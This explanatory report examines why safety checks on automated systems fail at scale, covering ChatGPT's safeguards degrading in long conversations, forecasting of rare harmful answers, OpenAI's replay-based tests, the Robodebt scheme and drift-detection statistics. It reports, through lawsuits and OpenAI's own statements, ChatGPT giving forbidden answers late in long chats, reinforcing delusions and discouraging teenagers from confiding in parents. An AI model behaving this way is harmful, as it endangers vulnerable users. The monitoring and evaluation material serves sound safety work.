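A third problem affected people who talked to ChatGPT for hours. After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its rules forbid. OpenAI also found that the classifiers meant to block harmful replies sometimes underestimated how serious those replies were, and it began adjusting the classifiers' thresholds.

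In the first section's example of longer use, every message carried the same risk. If that risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 300 messages is 26%. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 but doubles after every 100 messages, the chance is 50%. A test of short exchanges would measure only the initial risk, which would be accurate for most users but not for the heaviest ones.

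OpenAI first responded by announcing, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. These models work through a problem before answering and, by OpenAI's account, apply safety rules more consistently. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, parents would also be able to link their account to a teenager's and be notified if the system detected acute distress.

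By October, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and reported more than 95% reliability on it. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist, directs a Stanford laboratory that tested GPT-5 that month. She praised the model's advice on specific conditions but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

Some warning signs are spread across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use for a limited time. In difficult tests involving suicide and self-harm, the changes improved the rate of safe responses by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

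### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Trials also contain far fewer prompts than a deployment. The rule of three gives only an upper bound on the rate of something that never happened, whereas the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues uses how close the model came to doing it. It works in five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon, and collect prompts that might produce it.
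2. For each prompt, estimate p, the probability that an answer shows the behaviour. The direct way is to sample many answers. To save computation, the researchers mostly used the probability that the model gave to one particular harmful answer, or to a key word in it.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The line should be straight if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians often use for extreme values such as record floods.
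5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. This gives the score to expect from the most dangerous of the n prompts, which converts back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the most dangerous one draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the tenth most dangerous once in a million. The tenth marks the top 1%, so it shows what to expect from the worst of 100 prompts. A line through these two points, used here instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short, gives:

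| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one draws a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by two thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2 and then to 6.1. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

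The 86% success rate in the first section was for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a release look safer than it is. In a smaller experiment that checked whole answers for key harmful information, the researchers predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases.

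The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts score highest, and on whether future users send the same mix of prompts as the test. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. A random test of 1,000 messages would have a 90% chance of including no such messages, so the forecast would probably be based on the most dangerous prompts from other people. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage and updating the forecast during deployment, which would help as the mix changes. But someone must still first choose which behaviour to test for, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

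### New tests and replayed conversations

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two tests in October 2025, one for unhealthy emotional reliance and one for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 51% of cases on the reliance test and 27% on the other, while the October version scored 98% and 93%. The August version had scored 87% on an existing test about users who intend to harm themselves, so a good result on one kind of distress was little guide to results on another. The low scores exaggerate the problem, however, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its models handled badly.

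Both tests became part of OpenAI's standard safety review before a release, as the company confirmed with GPT-5.1 in November. By May 2026, OpenAI was also simulating long conversations with users in distress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which no single message reveals that someone may be in danger. It also describes separate tests for users under 18.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's tests measure whether an answer breaks the company's policy, when the important question is whether it helps or harms the user. Clinicians don't always agree on that question, and in OpenAI's own study they reached the same verdict on a response only 71% to 77% of the time. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, point out that nobody knows how closely small simulated test sets match how people really talk about their mental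 health. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

Tests made of hard cases cannot show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. To estimate this, OpenAI now replays real conversations, as it describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It removes the old model's last reply from a recent conversation, has the new model write another, and uses a third model to grade the result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares predictions from replays with what happened after release. Across 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least that factor, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while tests made of hard prompts did so in 7 of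 13, only slightly better than chance.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the replay did not closely reproduce ChatGPT's real operating conditions. With a perfect reproduction, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that the mix of conversations changed only modestly between releases. The rise of personal advice took about a year, so a company that replays recent conversations before every release would have a good chance of keeping up. Williams and colleagues warn that a major new feature could change the mix faster.

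Replays also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, the model could answer almost 5% of those messages badly without reaching that limit. If each of the 560,000 people sent just one such message a week, a 4% failure rate would mean 22,400 bad replies a week. The hard-case tests are therefore still necessary, even though they predict overall rates poorly.

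### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states still have to prove their claims in court.

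OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules that cover the whole industry rather than one company. In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

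Like the ratings in the April trial, those figures describe typical users. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, their average use would still be under 15 minutes a day.

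## Robodebt and the removal of a manual check

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It applied fixed rules written by officials and used no machine learning. One rule treated income as if it had arrived in equal fortnightly instalments, and the government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money.

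Robodebt is an unusually well-documented failure of automation. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The case is also a hard test for the idea that growth makes safety policies wrong, because this use of averaging was unlawful regardless of how many people it affected.

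### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases unemployment and student benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. The tax office usually has only a yearly total from each employer. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared these totals with the income people had declared. If the two differed and the person didn't supply fortnightly figures, the system divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights of the job.

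Take a simplified benefit of 500 Australian dollars a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and lawfully claims the benefit for the second half. If her employer has given the tax office the whole year as her period of work, the system spreads her wages over 26 fortnights:

| Second half of the year | What happened | After averaging |
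|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

With the 10% penalty that DHS often added, she would owe $6,435. The correct employment dates would have prevented this, but employers only had to state the financial year.

Averaging can also make a debt too small. Suppose someone on the same benefit all year hides earnings of $400 a fortnight for half of that time. They owe $1,950, but averaging spreads the earnings over the whole year, so more of them fall under the $100 allowance and the calculated debt is $1,300. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay. An article in The Conversation reports that in 2014 about 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to another.

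### What officers checked before automation

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the process used before Robodebt. Each year, the Department of Human Services found about 300,000 discrepancies between tax and benefit records, ranked them by risk, and gave roughly the top 20,000 to compliance officers. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could average a yearly income figure only after trying every other way to find the person's real income. They could also recognise that "Maccas" in one record and McDonald's in another were the same employer.

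In July 2015, DHS began working through the next 100,000 riskiest cases under new rules. Officers still handled each case, but they no longer contacted employers, and they averaged the tax data if the person didn't reply. The review requirement had therefore lost most of its value before DHS automated the process in 2016, because officers had stopped collecting the evidence they needed to judge a debt.

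People who received a letter now had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work they had done five or more years earlier. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. DHS left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would reply online.

Even people who replied could end up with a false debt. DHS wrote asking them to "confirm" their income, so a security guard confirmed a yearly total that was correct. The system averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777, which DHS later reduced to zero. A woman received a debt of $5,875 because her former employer had reported a full year's work. DHS's files had shown since 2010 that she left partway through the year, and an officer following the old process could have found that record.

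In six of the complaints Glenn investigated, DHS had demanded a total of $20,597, which it cut to $1,717 after reassessment. These cases show how much difference a manual check could make, but they don't give the error rate of the whole scheme, because people with false debts were more likely to complain.

### What the pilot tested

DHS ran a pilot with about 2,600 people in 2015. About 70% of the cases led to a debt, averaging $2,546. About 40% of people contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures. Appeals were rarer than usual.

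These results helped DHS estimate the money the scheme would raise and the work it would create, but they didn't establish whether the debts were correct. When DHS wrote up the pilot, it had decided only eight of the 45 appeals, and it had changed or cancelled the debt in seven of them. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, but the low appeal rate is still weak evidence of accuracy because DHS found a mistake in nearly every appeal it decided.

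The scheme depended on the assumption that people who owed nothing would receive the letter, understand it and reply. The Canberra Times reported that 58% of the first 1,000 people in the pilot had not responded. Officials took their silence for satisfaction. But many letters went to old addresses, and some people thought their dealings with the department had ended years before.

The pilot also used officers rather than the online system, so it didn't test whether people could enter their income themselves. DHS tried the online version on about 1,000 people in July 2016 and launched it fully in September, without properly evaluating the pilot.

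### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

Accounts of Robodebt often mention a rise from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week. This compares the number of files officers investigated with the number of letters the automated system sent. Both figures appear in the Royal Commission's overview, which is available in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The weekly figure is also a peak. DHS told Glenn that it planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, which is 39 times the old number but averages only 15,000 a week. The Australian Government's response to the Commission gives a total of 220,439 reviews under the first online version, before 2017, or about 11 weeks' worth at the peak rate. The comparison therefore fairly describes late 2016, but not a whole year.

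The type of case also changed. Officers had handled the riskiest 20,000 discrepancies each year, the interim process handled the next 100,000, and the online system handled the rest. Glenn noted that a larger share of these remaining cases may not have been debts at all. The base rate of real debts had probably fallen just as DHS stopped checking for false ones.

### Why the errors looked like successes

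Glenn found that about 20% of discrepancies ended without a debt under the online system. The share had been between 17% and 25.5% under the old process, so he saw no sign that accuracy had fallen. But the two figures measured different things, because officers had investigated whether people owed money under the old process, whereas the online system cleared people only if they showed that they didn't.

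Suppose DHS sends 1,000 letters and half of the recipients owe nothing. If 40% of those 500 people prove it, the system clears 200, or 20% of all cases. The other 300 receive false debts. Nobody knows the true share of recipients who owed nothing, but a steady 20% clearance rate was compatible with a very high rate of error.

The failure was silent because DHS recorded a debt whether a person had been overpaid or had just not replied. If the person then paid, the money counted towards the scheme's savings. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. DHS told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low. Recorded complaints were also reassuringly low, at less than 1% of letters, but DHS often corrected debts through "reassessments" that it didn't record as complaints.

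Glenn recommended testing a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who never replied. A random sample of 400 would have been enough to estimate the share of false debts to within about five percentage points. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, compliance officers could have checked that many in about a week.

### The warnings and what became of them

The failure did not stay silent inside the government. Lawyers, consultants and tribunal members repeatedly warned DHS or the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. The Commission's overview describes these warnings and the response to each:

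| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet and wrote that no new legislation was necessary |
| 2017 | Consultants at PwC criticised the scheme in a draft report | DHS never took delivery of the report |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside debts that rested only on averaging | DHS corrected those debts but kept using the method |
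| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | The departments never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for a debt that a recipient was challenging in court | DHS recalculated the debt as zero and sought the Solicitor-General's advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

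The New Daily (2023) reported that a PwC partner later agreed that the consultants had found "a lot of flaws" and clear evidence that the scheme would miss its savings target. The tribunal's decisions should have reached DSS, but DHS mostly didn't pass them on, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

Some of the people responsible for passing on warnings concealed them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, intentionally misled DSS officers preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared four others and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

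As a result, the Ombudsman's report did damage. Glenn recommended better letters and more help for recipients, but he also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". That condition made the conclusion nearly meaningless, because the main problem was that DHS had stopped collecting information. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the recommendations in a follow-up report. The Royal Commission found that DHS had dissuaded the office from raising legality in that follow-up.

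### Refunds, rulings and settlements

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS avoided a ruling in the first case, Masterton, by reducing the debt to zero. In the second, Amato, the government settled in November, and the court declared that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt.

In 2020, the government promised to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts totalling $1.751 billion. More people than that were affected, since some had never paid anything. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Some people went hungry, and some died by suicide.

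The government settled a class action for $112 million in November 2020. The Commission later uncovered evidence that the settlement had not taken into account, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. A judge approved this on 23 June 2026 as part of a $548.5 million package, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be $3,800. In September, parliament passed a bill exempting the compensation from income tests, so the payments won't reduce anyone's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). A dispute over the litigation funder's share went to an appeals court (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

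The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. SBS News reports that the scheme has cost more than $2.4 billion so far.

### A rule that growth exposed

The woman in the example would have received the same false debt if she had been the only person in the scheme. Robodebt therefore differs from a rule that becomes wrong as a deployment grows, such as the hypothetical detector in the first section, which would regain its precision if it were used only on the pilot's users again. Limiting Robodebt to 1,000 people would have reduced the number of false debts, but not each person's chance of getting one.

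Growth still explains much of the harm. DHS had used averaging since the early 1980s, but only as a last resort. It usually relied on payslips and payroll records instead, so the flaws in averaging rarely mattered. Checking 783,000 cases in the old way would have taken about 39 times as many officers. The expected savings depended on reviewing far more cases with far fewer staff, so DHS dropped the check to expand the reviews. At Waymo, by contrast, the check stayed in place while the fleet grew. DHS also planned the change as a single budget measure, so Robodebt was not an example of an organisation sliding gradually toward danger.

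Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, which shows that removing a check can do great damage even when a system starts at full size. In October 2013, the agency launched MiDAS, a rule-based system that looked for fraud in benefit claims across the state. MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, and it treated people who didn't answer a questionnaire as having committed fraud. A state review later found that 85% of about 40,000 fraud decisions made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 that involved some human work. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but the second figure suggests that involving a person is not enough if they don't investigate properly. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

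Growth also made Robodebt's flaw easier to notice. The Ombudsman received 241 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and January 2017, about one for every 900 reviews. At that rate, the July trial of 1,000 people would have produced about one complaint, which would have been easy to dismiss as an isolated mistake. With 20,000 letters going out a week, the false debts were national news within three months.

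DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 and responded to public criticism by improving the letters, adding a phone number and sending more of the complicated cases to officers. It then resumed the scheme with averaging still in place, without re-evaluating whether it could lawfully claim the money. The government's figures imply that about 929,000 of roughly 1.15 million reviews, or 81%, came after early 2017.

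The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that significant tribunal rulings reach senior officials and that front-line staff have better ways to report problems. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. An auditor with access to payroll records could have found the false debts without waiting for people to complain, but one that relied on the department's account could have been misled, as the Ombudsman was.

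## Detecting statistically that a threshold has gone wrong

A random sample of 400 debts would have exposed Robodebt's errors, but someone would have had to decide to take it. A statistical alarm runs without anyone having to suspect a problem. It tracks a number the system already produces, compares it with the same number from an earlier period, and alerts someone when the difference exceeds a set limit. The share of patients who trigger Epic's sepsis alert on a given day is a good test case because it rose from 9% to 21% early in the pandemic.

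### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, an answer below 5% counts as significant. To compare whole ranges of scores, analysts often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

F(s) is the share of cases that score s or less, and the maximum is over all scores s. Before the pandemic, 91% of patients scored below the alert's threshold, and afterwards 79% did, so D is at least 0.12. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 12 points in the share of patients who trigger the alert about 9% of the time with 50 patients in each sample, and about 2% of the time with 100.

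A statistical test can also become too sensitive at large volumes. If the starting share is 9%, a test comparing two samples of 10,000 cases can detect a change of 0.8 percentage points. With a million cases in each sample, it can detect a change of 0.08 points, which no reviewer would notice. A team that chose its test during a pilot could therefore get more and more alarms about trivial changes as the deployment grows.

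Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on two sets of small images. They altered the images in ten ways, such as adding noise or removing examples of one class, and gave each test between 10 and 10,000 images. The best method compared the classifier's output probabilities before and after the change, using a KS test for each class. It detected 19% of the changes from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Removing examples of one class, which changes the base rates, was among the hardest changes to detect. The method detected it only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

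### The population stability index

Lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. It sorts cases into bins and adds up the differences:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of earlier cases in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of new ones. With one bin for patients who trigger an alert and one for those who don't, the sepsis figures give

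PSI = (0.21 − 0.09) · ln(0.21/0.09) + (0.79 − 0.91) · ln(0.79/0.91)
PSI ≈ 0.102 + 0.017 ≈ 0.12

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.2 means moderate change, and above 0.2 means large change. The change here counts as only moderate, even though the share of patients with alerts more than doubled. The share would have had to rise to about 25% for the PSI to reach 0.2. Splitting the scores into more bins can raise the PSI but never lower it, so a hospital with access to the full range of scores might have seen a stronger signal.

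PSI works worst for rare events. If the share of flagged cases rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the two-bin PSI is only 0.02. A company could have ten times as many dangerous requests to review while its PSI dashboard showed a stable population.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten bins and a large set of earlier cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n, where n is the number of new cases. For 50 cases that is 0.18, almost enough for an alarm. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured the effect on a standard dataset about people's incomes. For 30 simulated days, Singh drew each day's cases from the same data, so every alarm was false, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With a PSI limit of 0.2, the number of days with an alarm was:

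| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

The KS test raised false alarms on at most 0.4 days at any of these sizes. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy, another common test, had almost no false alarms but also detected almost nothing. A monitor that rarely raises an alarm may be insensitive, so a team should test it on artificial changes before relying on it.

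### Adding up small deviations

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total of how far a daily figure exceeds its normal level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

xₜ is today's figure, μ is the normal level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total starts at zero and can't fall below it, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a limit, h. For the sepsis alert, let μ be 9%, k 3 points and h 15. If the share jumps to 21%, each day adds 21 − 9 − 3 = 9 points. The total is 9 after the first day and 18 after the second, so the alarm sounds on the second day.

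The real increase was more gradual. Wong and colleagues published the average daily share for each week, counted from the health systems' first COVID-19 case. If every day had its week's average, and nobody reset the chart after the alarm, the two methods would have shown:

| Week beginning | Patients with an alert | PSI | CUSUM at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9% | 0.00 | 0 |
| Day 7 | 11% | 0.00 | 0 |
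| Day 14 | 15% | 0.03 | 21 |
| Day 21 | 21% | 0.12 | 84 |
| Day 28 | 23% | 0.15 | 161 |

The CUSUM alarm would have sounded on day 18, when the PSI was still close to zero. Michigan's hospital paused its alerts between day 21 and day 28, after nurses complained, so the chart might have given managers three to ten days' warning. However, these figures are averages over 24 hospitals, and it is easy to choose good settings in hindsight.

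The settings also depend on the number of patients. In a ward with 20 patients, one extra alert moves the daily share by five points. Even if every patient's chance of an alert stayed at 9%, and patients and days were independent, this chart would give a false alarm about every five weeks. In a hospital with 600 patients, it would almost never give one, so managers could use a smaller allowance to detect smaller increases.

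Recent medical research uses CUSUM charts on several kinds of data. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* applies one to a measure of how far new cough recordings differ from those used in development. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests charts that show when chest X-ray software starts reporting a finding unusually often or unusually rarely. The FAMOS researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they acknowledge that this may miss other differences between patients. One site had a 30-day retention period for raw monitoring records, and the researchers extracted the study data after it had ended, so they couldn't reanalyse those records. To investigate a slow change, a hospital needs to keep its records for longer than the change takes.

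### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant for a single use. Running it every day for a year produces about 18 false alarms on average, and running 20 such tests every day produces 365. If the 20 tests are independent, at least one gives a false alarm on 64% of days. Engineers may then start ignoring the monitors, much as Claude Code's users stopped reading permission prompts.

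The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each raises an alarm only if its result would occur by chance less than 0.25% of the time. This reduces the expected number of false alarms to 18 a year, but it makes each test less sensitive. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the smallest change a test can detect rises from 0.8 to 1.2 points.

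Singh reports this trade-off too, but the detailed results don't support it. The false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction, and both are well below the 1.5 false-alarm days that even a single 5% test should produce in a month. The supposedly uncorrected tests were probably stricter than intended.

Statisticians have also developed tests that people can check as often as they like. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each patient at odds that are fair if the alert share is still 9%. When a patient triggers an alert, the gambler's money is multiplied by 21/9, or about 2.33. When a patient doesn't, it is multiplied by 79/91, or about 0.87. As long as the share really is 9%, the gambler breaks even on average:

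0.09 × (21/9) + 0.91 × (79/91) = 0.21 + 0.79 = 1

A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, no matter how long the game lasts. An alarm that sounds when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely. If the share has risen to 21%, the gambler typically reaches $20 within about 50 patients.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies the same principle with a method that learns how to bet from the data, so nobody has to guess the size of the change in advance. The method checks where each real outcome falls within the range the model predicted. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams of data, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. It gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases after an abrupt change and 189 after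 a gradual one, but 1,919 when the change began in a small part of the data and spread.

Farran also ran seven existing detectors with their default settings, and four of them gave false alarms in more than 90% of streams. Another, ADWIN, beat Farran's own method, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and average delays of 27 to 115 cases. But ADWIN doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate over longer periods, and a deployment may run for years.

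Farran's method has a different weakness when used to judge a safety policy. It detects changes in how well predictions match outcomes, so it would never flag a model that had been equally bad from the first day. If Epic's alert had always missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, the method would not have raised an alarm. It can also raise an alarm when a model improves, and it reacts more slowly after a long stable period.

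### Harmless changes and wrong predictions

Even a correct alarm about changing inputs doesn't mean the policy is failing. Rabanser and colleagues gave a classifier photographs of familiar objects from new angles. Their tests correctly detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The tests also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of a famous collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in one set lean slightly to the right.

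To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, the researchers used a second classifier to pick out the new examples that looked least like the old data, then checked whether the original model classified them correctly. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. In a real deployment, someone would still have to determine the correct label for each of those examples.

Another approach is to monitor calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match what happens. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt built an early system that continuously compares medical predictions with outcomes. *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* describes how their system updates a calibration curve as outcomes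 arrive and adjusts the length of a window of recent cases to detect growing errors. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reported that the usual alternative, updating models on a fixed schedule, was inefficient and sometimes made them worse.

Later researchers applied control charts to the same problem. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart whose user must specify in advance what kind of miscalibration to look for. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) instead describes a test that sorts patients into risk groups and compares the expected and actual number of events in each. In 2,000 simulated runs with a well-calibrated model, the false-alarm rate was 4.7% after 10,000 patients and 5.4% after 100,000. When the model's predictions were too extreme, the test detected this in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients.

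The false-alarm rate also stayed near 5% when the simulated patients had a different mix of risks. A calibration test should behave this way, but it can therefore miss a failing policy. If twice as many patients are seriously ill and each is scored correctly, the model remains well calibrated, but the nurses receive far more alerts than they can handle.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the outcomes

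Calibration tests require outcomes, which may arrive months later or never. Some methods try to estimate accuracy from the system's output alone. If scores are well calibrated probabilities, for instance, the average score of the flagged cases equals the precision. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes a system that predicts how well calibrated the model still is from summaries of new patients' data, such as their average risk score.

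It is also possible to estimate the base rate from the number of flags. If a detector catches a share s of harmful cases and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the share of all cases that it flags is r = s·b + f·(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Solving for b gives

b = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the invented detector in the first section, s is 90% and f is 1%. After the deployment grew, it flagged 1.178% of all cases, so b = (0.01178 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.2%, which is the true value. Without labelling any cases, the organisation could have calculated from this that precision had fallen to 15%.

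But the formula assumes that s and f haven't changed. In the jailbreak study, prompts from real users raised the false-alarm rate to at least 2.3 times the intended level. If the rate rose to 2.3 times the intended level here, the detector would flag 2.475% of cases, and the formula would give a base rate of 1.7% instead of the true 0.2%. The organisation would think 60% of its flags were correct when the true figure was 7%.

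Estimates of this kind are useful between checks of real outcomes, but they can't replace them.

### Measuring the policy itself

Measuring whether a policy still works is often easier than inferring it from changes in the inputs. In the invented deployment, harmful cases fall from about 39 in every 60 flags to nine, so one reviewer would find the drop in precision in a single day's work. The staffing problem would show up in the queue just as quickly.

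*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review of how hospitals should govern AI, recommends tracking changes in the data alongside measures such as the number of alerts, the time staff take to respond, and the override rate. The override rate is how often people reject the system's recommendations.

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. The low rate among Claude Code's users, for example, could reflect better requests or less careful reading. A high rate is also ambiguous, because staff may override good alerts when they are busy. Planted cases, such as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, are easier to interpret.

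Precision can also mislead when people act on the system's warnings. Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, of whom 120 would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors respond early and prevent 40 of those cases, only 80 will be recorded, and precision will appear to fall from 12% to 8%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains that this bias grows as the system becomes more successful. One remedy is to hide the output for a random group of patients and track their outcomes. But once doctors rely on the system, withholding it may put those patients at risk.

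### Cases below the threshold

Of these measures, only the planted commands show what the system missed. Reviewers rarely follow up cases that weren't flagged, so an organisation learns the true outcome mainly for flagged cases. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It makes a threshold that is too high harder to notice than one that is too low.

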